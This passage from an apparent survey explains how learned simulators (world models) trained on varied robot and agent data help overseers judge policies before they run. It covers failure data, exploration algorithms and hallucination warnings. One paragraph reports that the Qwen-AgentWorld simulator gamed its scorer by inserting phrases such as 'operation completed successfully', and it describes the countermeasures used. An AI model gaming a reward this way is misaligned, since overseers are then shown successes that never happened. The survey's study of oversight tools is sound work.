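The intercept is the predicted success rate for a policy that always fails, so it estimates how often the model turns a failure into a success. Adding the failure data lowered it from about 18 percent to 11 percent. At the other end of the line, the share of real successes that the model shows as failures rose from about 6 percent to 7 percent. The failure data therefore made the model somewhat more pessimistic about good policies, which an overseer would usually accept in return for fewer false successes. A line through 12 points gives only a rough idea of what happens at either end.

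The correlation hardly changed, rising from 0.93 to 0.95. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, but not where that line is. A simulator whose predictions followed y = 0.5x + 50 exactly would have a perfect correlation, but would predict a 50% success rate for a policy that always fails. An overseer deciding whether to approve a policy therefore also needs to see the fitted line.

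Two other video models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, had correlations of 0.33 and 0.67 in the same test. ProWorld had already reached 0.93 without the failure data, so most of its lead must have come from something else. It may have done better because it predicts the robot's joint or gripper positions as well as the camera images and gives both to the policy. Its training on the robot and tasks used in the test may also have helped.

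### Altering actions without knowing the outcome

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, trained a video model called HF-WM to predict failures they had no recordings of. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by reopening the gripper after it had closed, keeping it shut when it should have opened, or moving the arm to one side. They left the actions unchanged in about half of the training clips so that the model would not get worse at predicting ordinary behaviour.

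Nobody had recorded what happened after the altered actions, so the model had no correct video to copy. The model generated four videos for each action sequence, and the team scored them in two ways. A program checked whether the robot moved as the altered actions specified. A vision-language model answered eight yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether an object floated without support, and did not count a failed task as a fault. The team then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring videos more likely.

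Both scores were necessary. With only the physics score, the model tended to produce either nearly motionless scenes, which rarely break physical rules, or plausible motion that contradicted the actions. With only the action score, the robot moved correctly but the objects did not.

A model can learn from this method which outcomes are possible, but not how often each one occurs. If a gripper closes on the rim of a cup, the cup might lift, tip over or slip away, and a video of any of these could pass all eight questions. In ProWorld's replays, the physics simulator determined the outcome. An overseer needs those frequencies to estimate a failure rate, so altered actions with known outcomes are more useful when someone can produce them.

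The failure training also had a fairly small effect on video quality. On a test set split equally between ordinary and failed runs, it raised image accuracy by 0.25 decibels and reduced the error in following actions by about 6 percent. By comparison, adding 83,000 recordings of people handling objects had raised image accuracy by 3.5 decibels. However, HF-WM followed actions almost equally well on ordinary and failed runs, while most other models did worse on the failed ones.

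Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM as a policy evaluator on six policies that had each run in the same 90 real sessions, 540 evaluations in all. GPT-5 labelled each attempt in the generated videos as a success or failure. The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983, though any correlation over six policies is imprecise.

This test was easier than the ones in *PlayWorld* and *ProWorld*, where the policy chose its actions based on the generated images. HF-WM instead received the first image and the actions the policy had taken in the real session. Those actions contain clues about the outcome, since a robot that reaches down a second time probably missed the first time. An overseer judging a policy before it runs won't have these clues, so the result better supports using HF-WM to reconstruct past runs than to approve new ones.

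### Simulating a computer in text

A simulator for a software agent can work entirely in text. The agent issues a command, a click or a tool call (a request to another program in a fixed format), and a language model writes what the real system would return. For a command, this is the terminal output. For a click, it is a text outline of the next screen, with its buttons and fields. For a tool call, it is the data the other program would send back.

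Much of the difficulty is tracking things that aren't on the screen. When an agent deletes a folder, the terminal usually prints nothing. The simulator still has to account for the deletion, so that any program that needs the folder fails and a file listing 20 turns later omits it.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained simulators for seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering, tool calls, web search, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. They used more than 10 million recorded trajectories from three sources. The main source was agents working through automatically generated tasks on real systems. The second was public material such as terminal recordings and tool-call logs, which included unusual commands and rare errors. The third was trajectories the company had accumulated while developing its own models. The team also added texts on subjects such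 as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's information system, for example, takes medical knowledge.

They filtered out cycles in which an agent got an error and tried again, and turns in which a click left the screen unchanged, usually because the system was slow. They had good reason to remove the unchanged screens, which would have taught the simulator to copy the previous screen whatever the agent did. But a weak agent may repeat a failing request or click a disabled button, and a simulator trained on few examples of this may show progress where the agent would be stuck. An overseer who expects to judge weak agents would want to keep the cases where the action itself had no effect.

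The team tested the simulators on 2,170 single predictions. Another language model compared each prediction with the real system's response and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

| Model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen-AgentWorld model | 58.7 |
| The same model before simulator training | 54.7 |
| Smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model | 56.4 |
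| The same model before simulator training | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.4, a general model | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a general model | 57.8 |

Training on interaction records helped, especially for the smaller model, but the best general models of the time did almost as well without it. Every model did worst on web search, where the highest score was 37.8, because search results depend on facts that change constantly. The team chose high-quality test trajectories from strong agents working on standard tasks, so the scores don't show how well the simulators would predict what happens to a clumsy or malicious agent.

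In another experiment, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal records alone. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores also rose on software engineering (52.0 to 63.5), search (20.2 to 32.0) and tool calls (53.5 to 58.5). The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. The gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may also have been learning what kind of answer scored well.

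That possibility is serious because the simulator did learn to influence its scorer during reinforcement learning. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. An overseer reading such a prediction would see a success that might never have happened, as with the carrot in the empty gripper. To counter this, the team based a tenth of the reward on programs that checked for correct answers, and required exact matches for output that the simulator could work out.

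### Training on several agents and testing on others

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of behavioural diversity for text simulators. The test used SciWorld, a text-based laboratory where agents carry out simple experiments. One simulator learned from 4,000 trajectories by GPT-4o, and another learned from 1,000 each by GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

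The team then ran four other agents in both simulators. None of these had supplied training data for either one.

| Held-out agent | Real success rate | Predicted, trained on one agent | Predicted, trained on four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 percent | 5.6 percent | 13.4 percent |
| GPT-4-turbo | 36.8 percent | 32.3 percent | 51.3 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.4 percent | 28.7 percent | 52.3 percent |
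| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0 percent | 36.9 percent | 56.9 percent |

Training the simulator on four agents instead of one reduced the average error in the predicted success rate from 11.3 percentage points to 6.3. It also corrected the ranking of the four agents, since the simulator trained on one agent had placed GPT-4-turbo above GPT-4.1. However, the prediction for GPT-4-turbo became much less accurate, and the simulator now overestimated all four success rates. The simulator trained on one agent had underestimated them, a bias that an overseer might have preferred.

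Li and colleagues emphasise a different measure. They took the actions each agent had chosen in the simulator, replayed them in the real environment, and divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's ordinary success rate. A ratio near 1 suggests that plans made in the simulator also work in reality. With the more varied data, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.49 to 0.81. They explain that weak agents take actions that don't serve the task, and so reach situations missing from a strong agent's records.

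The results for the other agents were less clear. The ratio stayed the same for GPT-4.1, fell from 0.92 to 0.82 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rose further above 1 for GPT-4-turbo. The improvement for GPT-4o-mini is only about eight more successful replays in a test set of roughly 200. All four agents that supplied the varied data were fairly capable, so the experiment doesn't show what adding a weak or random agent would do.

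The same researchers also tested something close to oversight of single actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent can't undo a purchase. They let agents check the likely result in a simulator before buying, and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to two checks, success rates rose for all seven agents, and GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18 to 33 percent. But with up to 50 checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was only 26 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changed the agent's behaviour and made the simulator's predictions less reliable. An overseer who sends a rejected plan back for revision could face the same problem.

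### Predicting outcomes without a simulator

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) studied how well a model predicts whether unfamiliar agents will succeed at a task. The model compares the actions and responses in an agent's run with a few labelled successes and failures on the same task. It isn't a simulator, because it doesn't predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. But like a learned simulator, it learns from recorded behaviour, and the team varied which agents supplied the records.

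One study used runs from three agents, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, on tasks in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis. It measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a successful run above a failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. When the training data came from one agent, accuracy on the other two averaged 0.795. Adding a second agent's runs raised accuracy on the remaining one to 0.835, which closed more than half of the gap to the accuracy of about 0.86 on agents seen in training.

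Gill and colleagues attribute this to the variety of agents, because all the agents worked on the same tasks and training lasted equally long. But adding an agent also added runs, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of having more runs.

However many agents and benchmarks the training data included, the outcome predictor was no more accurate on a new benchmark than an untrained version of it. Training on more varied agents helped it predict outcomes for new agents, but not in new environments. The Qwen Team's terminal training did transfer to other environments, perhaps because their simulator started as a large language model with general knowledge of software, while the outcome predictor is a small network that learns almost everything from the recorded runs.

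The outcome predictor could help an overseer decide when to stop an agent that is already running. When Gill and colleagues stopped only the runs with the most confident predictions, 45 percent of customer-service runs ended early, and the predictions for those runs were right 84 percent of the time. On the medical tasks, the predictor was close to chance. Because it predicts task success, it could give a high score to an agent that does the task in a harmful way.

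### What counts as random or intermediate for a language model

Random commands still move a robot arm, and sometimes make it hit something. Random typing is much less informative. Three random lowercase letters spell "pwd", a command that shows the current folder, about once in 17,576 attempts, and nearly all other attempts produce only an error message. To be useful, a software agent's random behaviour therefore has to consist of valid actions, such as clicking a randomly chosen button or running a randomly chosen command on a randomly chosen file.

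Developers can also make a language model's choices more random by raising its sampling temperature, which makes less likely words more common. Like adding noise to an expert, this rarely changes the model's goal.

Intermediate behaviour can come from smaller models, earlier checkpoints, or strong models with vague instructions or missing tools. Engineers can also adapt ProWorld's method by replaying a successful session with one command changed, so that it has the wrong path or runs out of order. This is easier with software than with a robot, because an engineer can often copy the whole system, run the altered command on the copy and record the real outcome. Guessing at outcomes, as HF-WM does, is necessary only when a realistic copy is impossible, for example when an action involves a payment or an email to a real person.

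Random and intermediate data are unlikely to contain the behaviour that worries overseers most, which is skilled action towards a bad goal, such as switching off a system's logs before copying private files. Weak agents would seldom manage this, and random ones almost never would. The records therefore need to include skilled agents pursuing unusual goals, some of them harmful, in a copy of the system. Such records would resemble the "play" data for robots.

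### What pretraining supplies

Most simulators of both kinds start from a model already trained on a huge amount of video or text. Zhu explains that a language model may learn something about how the world works from this training, and that further training on interaction records can improve its predictions of what actions will do.

Li and colleagues measured the difference by asking general models to predict the next response word for word. In ALFWorld, a text-based household, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65 percent of the time without examples and 77 percent with three. A much smaller model trained on 40,000 trajectories was right 99.9 percent of the time. On a set of tool calls, no general model matched the response exactly, while the small trained model did so 49 percent of the time. Part of this gap probably comes from wording, because a general model can predict the right event but describe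 it differently. In the Qwen Team's test, where the scorer allowed for such differences, general models came close to the specialised one.

Pretraining can supply knowledge of events that no agent has recorded. A language model trained on manuals, error reports and accounts of accidents may correctly predict that a certain command erases a disk, even if no trajectory shows this happening. This helps in the same way as the engineers' knowledge of the drop did on the ten-square platform. An overseer who calculates coverage from interaction records alone will miss this benefit, but can't easily check which facts the model has learned.

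General knowledge doesn't include the details of a particular system, though. A model may be able to predict what deleting a database does but have no information about whether the company has a backup. The Qwen Team found that training agents in their simulator worked well only if they gave the simulator a detailed enough description of the starting state. Li and colleagues gave their simulators the full starting state in two environments, and accuracy there was about 99 percent or higher. In TextWorld and WebShop, where they could not, accuracy was 70 to 79 percent, although those environments were also harder in other ways.

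Video pretraining seems to leave a larger gap. A model can learn from video how carrots and towels look and move, but videos rarely come with a record of the exact forces or motor commands that caused the movement. All the models in the PlayWorld comparison were pretrained, and those then trained on human-collected data still showed objects in empty grippers. A model for robots therefore has to learn what happens on contact from interaction records. A model for software agents needs such records mainly to learn about the particular system and about behaviour that people seldom write down.

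### Two versions of the starting mix

The shares in the general starting mix can stay the same for both kinds of agent, but the sources should differ:

| Share | Robot arm | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | Successful runs by several policies and by people | Successful runs by models from several developers |
| 30 percent | Near misses, including replays with a shifted grasp | Runs by weaker models, and replays with one altered command |
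| 30 percent | Robot play with varied instructions | Valid actions chosen at random, and skilled agents with unusual or harmful goals in a copied system |
| 10 percent | Supervised runs of the policy under review | Runs of the agent under review in a copied system |

No study has tested either version. For robots, ProWorld's result suggests that even a third of the near-miss share, or 10 percent of all the data, can noticeably reduce false successes. For language models, adding a model from a new developer is probably better than adding more runs from a familiar model, since Li and colleagues and Gill and colleagues both found benefits from using several agents.

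The last row is much easier to obtain for software agents than for robots. An engineer can run a software agent hundreds of times in disposable copies of a system, while each robot run takes time and may break something. If the copy is realistic enough, the overseer may not need a learned simulator for those tasks and can save it for actions whose effects reach beyond the copy.

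## Collecting the missing data by exploration

An overseer who knows which records are missing may be able to collect them in the fewest attempts by sending an agent straight to the right place. The platform's specification requires about 5,000 records of a forward step from square 9. A robot that walks to square 9, takes one random action and stops will produce them in about 15,000 attempts. The robot that walks to random squares would need ten times as many attempts.

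This works on the platform because the overseer knows which step is missing and how to get a robot there. In a larger environment, the overseer may know neither. Exploration algorithms look for situations that the records cover poorly and learn policies that reach them.

### Spreading visits evenly

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, look for behaviour that spreads an agent's time over states as evenly as possible. They measure evenness by entropy:

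entropy = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, and entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
3. Give each state a reward of roughly −log d(s). A square that takes up 40 percent of the time is then worth 0.9, and one that takes up 1 percent is worth 4.6.
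4. Use an ordinary planning or learning algorithm to find a policy that scores well on this reward.
5. Add that policy to the collection with a small weight, shrink the other weights to make room, and return to step 2.

To collect data, the agent picks one policy from the collection at random and follows it for a whole attempt. Blending the policies' actions at every step can work less well, because two policies used in separate attempts may reach more states than an average of the two.

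This objective counts states but not actions, so a robot could spend equal time on all ten squares without stepping back from square 10. The overseer can fix this by making the robot act at random after it reaches a square.

A harder problem to fix is that a collection can miss a state entirely and still have nearly maximal entropy. With 1,000 states, the maximum is 6.908, and a collection that never visits one of them can reach 6.907. The score is almost the same even if the missing state is the hazard. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows that getting within about 1/S of the maximum is enough to guarantee coverage, where S is the number of states. But with the algorithm from Hazan and colleagues, the number of attempts this takes grows with the fifth power of S.

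### Searching for each state in turn

Jin and colleagues instead search for a way to reach each state separately. They call the problem reward-free exploration, because the agent has to collect all its data before anyone tells it what the reward will be. An overseer who doesn't yet know which questions will come up is in much the same position. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a state and a step number, such as square 9 at step 8. Set the reward to 1 for being there at that step and 0 for everything else.
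2. Run a standard learning algorithm on this reward, and keep all the policies it tries.
3. Change these policies so that they act at random once they reach the chosen state at the chosen step.
4. Repeat for every other state and step. The platform has 11 states if we count "fallen" as one, and 12 steps, which makes 132 searches.
5. Pick policies at random from everything collected, run them, and record what happens.
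6. Estimate each transition probability from the counts in these records.

The resulting data have a concentrability coefficient of at most 2SAH for every policy, where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps. This bound is 792 for the platform. The bound doesn't cover states that are almost impossible to reach.

The guarantee about the simulator is more useful to an overseer. With enough records, the simulator estimates the expected reward of every policy, for every reward function at once, to within a chosen error ε. For example, if the reward is 1 when the robot has fallen by the last step and 0 otherwise, the simulator's predicted chance of a fall is within ε of the real chance for any policy, good or bad.

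Jin and colleagues prove that the number of exploratory attempts must grow at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many as an agent needs to learn a single task with a known reward. The extra factor of S arises because the agent must learn where each action leads in enough detail to answer any question about the destination. Their own method needs more attempts than this minimum. For the platform with ε at 0.05, the formula gives about 31 trillion attempts, before including its constant and logarithms.

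That figure is a worst case over all environments of the platform's size, so it is a poor basis for a budget. The formulas are more useful for comparing plans. For small errors, halving ε quadruples the number of attempts needed, and doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it.

Later methods are simpler and need less data. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate searches and steers the agent directly towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error over all policies and rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant for when only N reward functions matter. The amount of data it needs grows with S rather than S², and only with the logarithm of N. An overseer could include "the robot falls" among the N rewards, and the method would find a policy that falls about as often as possible. This would help the overseer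 learn how bad things could get, but the variant is designed to find good policies for those rewards, not to evaluate every other policy.

The guarantee leaves out states that are very hard to reach, which is a problem for anyone worried about rare disasters. Jin and colleagues ignore a state if no policy can reach it at a given step with a probability above ε/(2SH²), which for the platform is about one in 63,000. Such states can't change any answer by more than the permitted error. But if the overseer wants to show that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts, an error of 0.05 is far too large. Cutting it to 0.0001 would multiply the leading term in the amount of exploration required by 250,000.

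### Using coverability as a guide

An agent cannot feasibly search every state when the states are camera images. Xie and colleagues proved that it can still explore efficiently if coverability is low, even without knowing which data distribution would give good coverage. Their algorithm is designed for one task, whereas *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2024) uses coverability to define an objective for collecting data that would serve any task.

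The objective, called L₁-Coverage, resembles the concentrability coefficient. For each policy, it divides how often the policy visits a state-action pair by how often the data contain that pair, then averages this ratio over the policy's visits. The score is the highest average among all the policies considered, and a lower score is better. A small constant in the formula keeps the ratio finite for pairs missing from the data.

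Using the average ratio instead of the largest makes the objective much easier to satisfy. Suppose a policy spends 99 percent of its steps on pairs with a ratio of 1, and 1 percent on a pair with a ratio of 100. Its largest ratio, the concentrability coefficient, is 100, but its average ratio is about 2.

Amortila and colleagues use the simulator's squared error on the data to limit its error on the policy, and this limit applies even if the rare pair is the step off the edge. If the simulator is completely wrong about that pair and right about everything else, its average error on the policy's steps is 0.01 and its mean squared error on the data is 0.0001. From the squared error, their formula gives a limit of about 0.028 on the average error. The guarantee therefore holds, but the overseer has to be able to detect an error that affects one record in 10,000.

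When the environment is known, the algorithm adds policies one at a time, much as in maximum-entropy exploration. On the platform, the reward for a pair at a given step could be

(1/30) / (1 + total probability that earlier policies visit the pair at that step)

A pair that no earlier policy visits is worth 1/30, compared with 1/150 for a pair that ten earlier policies each reach with probability 0.4. The next policy therefore gains five times as much from visiting the unvisited pair.

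For an unknown environment, they propose a version called CODEX:

1. Fit a simulator to the records so far.
2. Calculate a set of policies that would cover the simulated environment well.
3. Run one of them in the real environment and add the result to the records.
4. Repeat, and finally return a mixture of all the policies calculated along the way.

The argument for CODEX is that, in each round, if the simulator is accurate, policies that cover the simulation also cover reality, and if it isn't, running those policies tends to expose the error and improve the next simulator. The number of attempts it needs depends on coverability, the number of steps and the number of candidate simulators, but not on the number of possible images. Like Uehara and Sun's guarantee, the proof assumes that the true environment is one of the candidates.

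Amortila and colleagues tested their objective on a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They gave the algorithm the environment's rules, so the experiment tested coverage, not a learned simulator. The algorithm reached about twice as many distinct states as either maximum-entropy exploration or random actions, and only it explored the hills on both sides. The maximum-entropy policies had higher entropy, though, so an overseer who compared the methods by entropy would have chosen one that reached fewer states.

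### Seeking disagreement

With images, it is hard even to count how often an agent has been somewhere. A common alternative is to train several predictors on the same records and send the agent where their predictions differ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced Plan2Explore, the method that Chen and colleagues later used to collect exploratory data. It has four repeating steps, which start from a few random attempts:

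1. Train a simulator on the records.
2. Train five small predictors on the same records. Each one predicts a compressed version of the next image from the current state and action.
3. Inside the simulator, train a policy to reach places where the five predictions differ.
4. Run that policy in the real environment and add the results to the records.

The measure of disagreement is the variance of the predictions, which is the sum of their squared distances from their mean, divided by one less than the number of predictors. Suppose the platform's records include many forward steps from square 3, and the five predictors place the robot at 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 and 4.0 after another one, a variance of 0.005. The records contain no forward step from square 10, and the predictors place the robot at 11, 12, 10, 11 and 11 after that step, a variance of 0.5. The explorer therefore earns 100 times as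 much reward for stepping forward from square 10 as from square 3.

An older approach, often called curiosity, rewards an agent for prediction error. This fails when part of the environment is random. On a slippery square where a forward step works half the time, the best single prediction is half a square of movement. That prediction is always wrong by half a square, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however many records the agent collects. The agent can keep stepping there forever and never visit the edge.

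The predictors' disagreement about that square shrinks as they train on more records. If each predictor learned the average movement from its own sample of ten records, the variance between their predictions would be about 0.025. With 1,000 records each, it would be about 0.00025. They would all predict a movement of about half a square, which is wrong for every individual step, but because they would agree, the agent would have no reason to stay.

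Disagreement also lets the agent plan a route to an unfamiliar place many steps away, because the agent can compare the five predictions before going there. Prediction error is only available after the agent has seen what happened, when the place is no longer new. In the experiments, Plan2Explore did better than a version that could only assess states it had already reached or states one step away.

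Sekar and colleagues compared exploratory data with data from an agent pursuing a goal, using a simulated two-legged cheetah and again measuring task score. A simulator trained on data from an agent learning to run forward was good enough to train that agent to run forward. When they used it for running backward or for flipping in either direction, the results were about as poor as with random data. A simulator trained on Plan2Explore's data worked well for all four tasks.

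The approach is still in use. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses curiosity from a world model to choose a robot's actions, so that the robot collects images that improve its vision.

Low disagreement does not show that the predictions are right, because predictors trained on the same records can make the same mistake. After training on thousands of forward steps on squares 1 to 9, all five might confidently predict that a step from square 10 takes the robot to square 11. The variance would be near zero, so disagreement would not lead the explorer to test that step.

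The method is also limited because each predictor gives only an average. An action that always moves the robot one square has the same average as one that moves it either zero or two squares with equal chance. The explorer gets no extra reward for finding out which is true, though the difference could determine whether a robot on square 9 goes over the edge.

### A test on 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026) report one of the broadest tests of targeted data collection in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" to mean simulated video that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and argue that gaps in coverage are its main cause.

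Hansen and Wang built a dataset of 65,600 trajectories from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. It contains 427 hours of video along with every action and reward. The behaviour came from experts, random actions, doing nothing, people playing with a keyboard, and a curiosity-driven agent. Hansen and Wang also weakened, reversed, dropped or repeated experts' actions, and often switched behaviour partway through an attempt. For example, the agent might reach an unusual state through a stretch of noise, and the expert would then take over, so the dataset included examples of recovery.

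They trained a simulator with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten back. One part of it compresses images and reconstructs them, and another predicts the next compressed image from past ones and the action. They found three kinds of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the simulator misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. For an unfamiliar maze, it might put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
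- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a rollout. In the game Pong, the ball might jump back into play after a point.

They also developed three warning signals that can be computed without knowing the real outcome. The first turns a predicted compressed image into a picture, compresses it again and measures how much the compressed version has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of generating it. The third generates the prediction several times from different random starting points and measures the spread. Because all three signals rise in scenes with a lot of motion, the researchers divide each one by the amount of motion.

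On about 9,000 recorded sequences that the simulator had not trained on, each signal had a correlation of about −0.80 with the simulator's accuracy, so a stronger warning usually meant a worse rollout. The signals may be less informative than this suggests, because the amount of motion in the scene identified diverging scenes about as well. Motion alone scored 0.93 and the signals scored 0.92 to 0.94, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The signals had a clearer advantage at detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion.

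The spread between random starting points also has the same weakness as raw prediction error. If a forward step slips half the time, a perfect simulator should produce different outcomes from different starting points, so the spread would stay high there permanently.

#### Resampling old records

Some gaps come from how often training uses each record. The 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26 percent of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7 percent. Hansen and Wang continued training but sampled tasks with equal probability instead of frames. Rollout accuracy on the 200 familiar tasks rose by 0.88 decibels, and predictions depended more on the action.

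Balancing the data across tasks requires no new data, but it can't supply what nobody recorded. On the ten unseen tasks, rollouts were no more accurate than before. It also doesn't balance the behaviours within each task, so a rare failure within a task would remain rare.

#### Comparing sources of new data

Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task from each of five sources, covering the ten unseen tasks and ten familiar ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the simulator on each source's data. The table gives rollout accuracy on the unseen tasks, in decibels above or below a baseline that repeats the last real image. It also gives planning scores from 0 to 1, which measure how well an agent does when it uses the simulator to choose its actions.

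| New data | Accuracy on expert behaviour | Accuracy on human play | Planning, unseen tasks | Planning, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.22 | −10.82 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Doing nothing | −0.09 | 1.41 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random | 1.74 | 3.59 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | 2.66 | 3.35 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert | 2.64 | 3.04 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | 2.20 | 5.58 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
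| All combined | 3.41 | 4.63 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

Curiosity-driven exploration reached about 90 percent of the expert's planning score on the unseen tasks, without needing anyone who could do them. Hansen and Wang based curiosity on the warning signal from compressing an image twice. The agent tried out action sequences in the simulator, then carried out the one with the strongest predicted signal.

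The combined set has the highest planning score on unseen tasks, but its advantage could come from the amount of data, the variety or both. It apparently pools the other sets, which would make it about five times as large, and there was no comparison with 250 trajectories from a single source. On the familiar tasks, it scored lower than the human play, expert and curiosity sets, and even lower than doing nothing.

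Random data made the simulator far more accurate on the unseen tasks, yet the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Chance may explain part of the drop, since each score averages only three attempts at each of ten tasks. Hansen and Wang suggest that random behaviour doesn't guarantee broad coverage and that planning depends mostly on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that lead to the goal. Random attempts probably also contained few high rewards, so the part of the model that predicts reward had little to learn from.

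Another possible cause is the planner, which starts its search from actions suggested by a policy trained to copy recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning taught that policy to copy random actions, the search would have started from worse suggestions, however accurate the simulator was. The even lower score for doing nothing fits this explanation, but Hansen and Wang did not test it. On familiar tasks, where the model had already trained on much better behaviour, both kinds of data raised the score.

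For an overseer, the accuracy columns matter more. Training on random data gave better predictions of human play than training on expert or curiosity data, despite a much lower planning score. Anyone choosing data by planning score would have discarded a source that was better for predicting unfamiliar behaviour. Training on human play gave the best predictions of human play, better than training on the combined set. If the overseer can get records of behaviour close to that of the agent under review, adding a lot of other data may dilute them.

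These measures average over whole images, so they don't show whether any of the simulators could predict an accident. All the tasks were also simulated, so a curious agent could crash any number of times.

### When exploration is dangerous

Outside a simulation, an exploration algorithm can cause the accidents that the overseer wants to prevent. Jin and colleagues' method would treat "fallen" as another state to reach and train robots to fall off the platform as reliably as possible. An agent that seeks out situations where its predictors disagree would go to the edge, because they disagree there.

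*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) argues that an agent can explore safely with almost no increase in the amount of data it needs. But an explorer that always obeys a safety constraint collects no data on what happens when another agent breaks it, and the overseer may need that data.

Planning offers some protection because Plan2Explore chooses its destinations before it moves. An overseer can run the exploration policy in the simulator first and veto some of those destinations. The overseer would need to know about the danger from another source, though, because the simulator may have no record of it.

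The overseer can also get records of dangerous situations in less dangerous ways.

| Method | Example | Main cost | What the records miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A software agent in a copied system, or a robot in a physics simulator | Building the copy and keeping it faithful | Anything the copy gets wrong |
| Low-stakes stand-in | A plastic cup instead of porcelain, or a mat below the edge | Making the stand-in behave like the real thing until the accident | What happens after a real accident |
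| Careful human exploration | People steering a robot close to a hazard | Many hours of work, and some accidents | Things people can't or won't do |
| Perturbed demonstrations | An expert's walk with one action changed | Limiting the changes so that none causes harm | States far from the expert's path |

A sandbox allows the most freedom, since agents can fail in it thousands of times. But a simulator trained there will learn the sandbox's mistakes, and more sandbox records won't reveal them. Suppose the sandbox is a physics program that sets the chance of slipping at 0.05 when it is really 0.1. The overseer could detect the error by having a real robot take 500 forward steps on the safe squares, which should produce about 50 slips instead of the 25 the program predicts. This kind of check only works for effects that also occur somewhere safe.

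A simulator trained on stand-ins can learn the wrong consequences. If the robot falls onto a mat and climbs back up, the simulator may learn that falls are harmless. It is safer to end each recording at the fall and label it a failure, so that the simulator learns what leads to a fall without learning that the robot recovers.

People can recognise a hazard they have never touched, which no exploration bonus can do. But they are expensive and still have accidents. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors did, although discarding the records of those accidents did not noticeably harm the finished agent. People also move in their own way, and in Hansen and Wang's experiment human play was less useful than expert data for predicting an expert.

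Perturbed demonstrations take the least effort if an expert is available. Noise throughout the attempt would rarely take the platform's expert as far as the edge, so it is better to choose where the change happens. For example, the robot that walks to square 9, takes one random action and then stops can get no further than square 10. Before each change, somebody has to work out the worst thing the altered action could do, which is difficult when nobody knows what will happen.

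For some states, none of these methods is acceptable. No one should switch off a working hospital system to see what happens, and a copy may leave out the people who depend on the real system. The overseer can instead reject any agent that the simulator predicts will enter such a state, as the platform's specification does with square 10. This doesn't require records of what happens in those states.

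## Checking that the simulator learned the effects of actions

On the platform, a simulator could fit expert records perfectly while ignoring actions. Average error doesn't reveal this fault, so the overseer has to check separately whether its predictions change correctly when the action changes.

### When the state alone predicts the outcome

Suppose a policy π takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and T(s′ | s, a) is the real chance that this leads to state s′. Someone who watched the policy without noting its actions would see s′ follow s with probability

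T^π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simulator may learn this average, which does not depend on the action, instead of T itself. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has only one term, and the average is right for that action. The simulator then has no error on the expert's records, even if it would make the same prediction for every other action.

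For example, a boiler is either cool or hot. An expert switches the heater on whenever the boiler is cool and off whenever it is hot.

| Boiler now | Heater | In the expert's records? | Real chance of being hot next | Prediction that ignores the heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | On | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cool | Off | No | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hot | Off | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Hot | On | No | 1 | 0.2 |

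When the expert controls the heater, the boiler is hot about 53 percent of the time. If an agent never switched the heater off, the boiler would soon be hot all the time, and if an agent never switched it on, a cool boiler would stay cool. The simulator predicts that the boiler would be hot 53 percent of the time in both cases.

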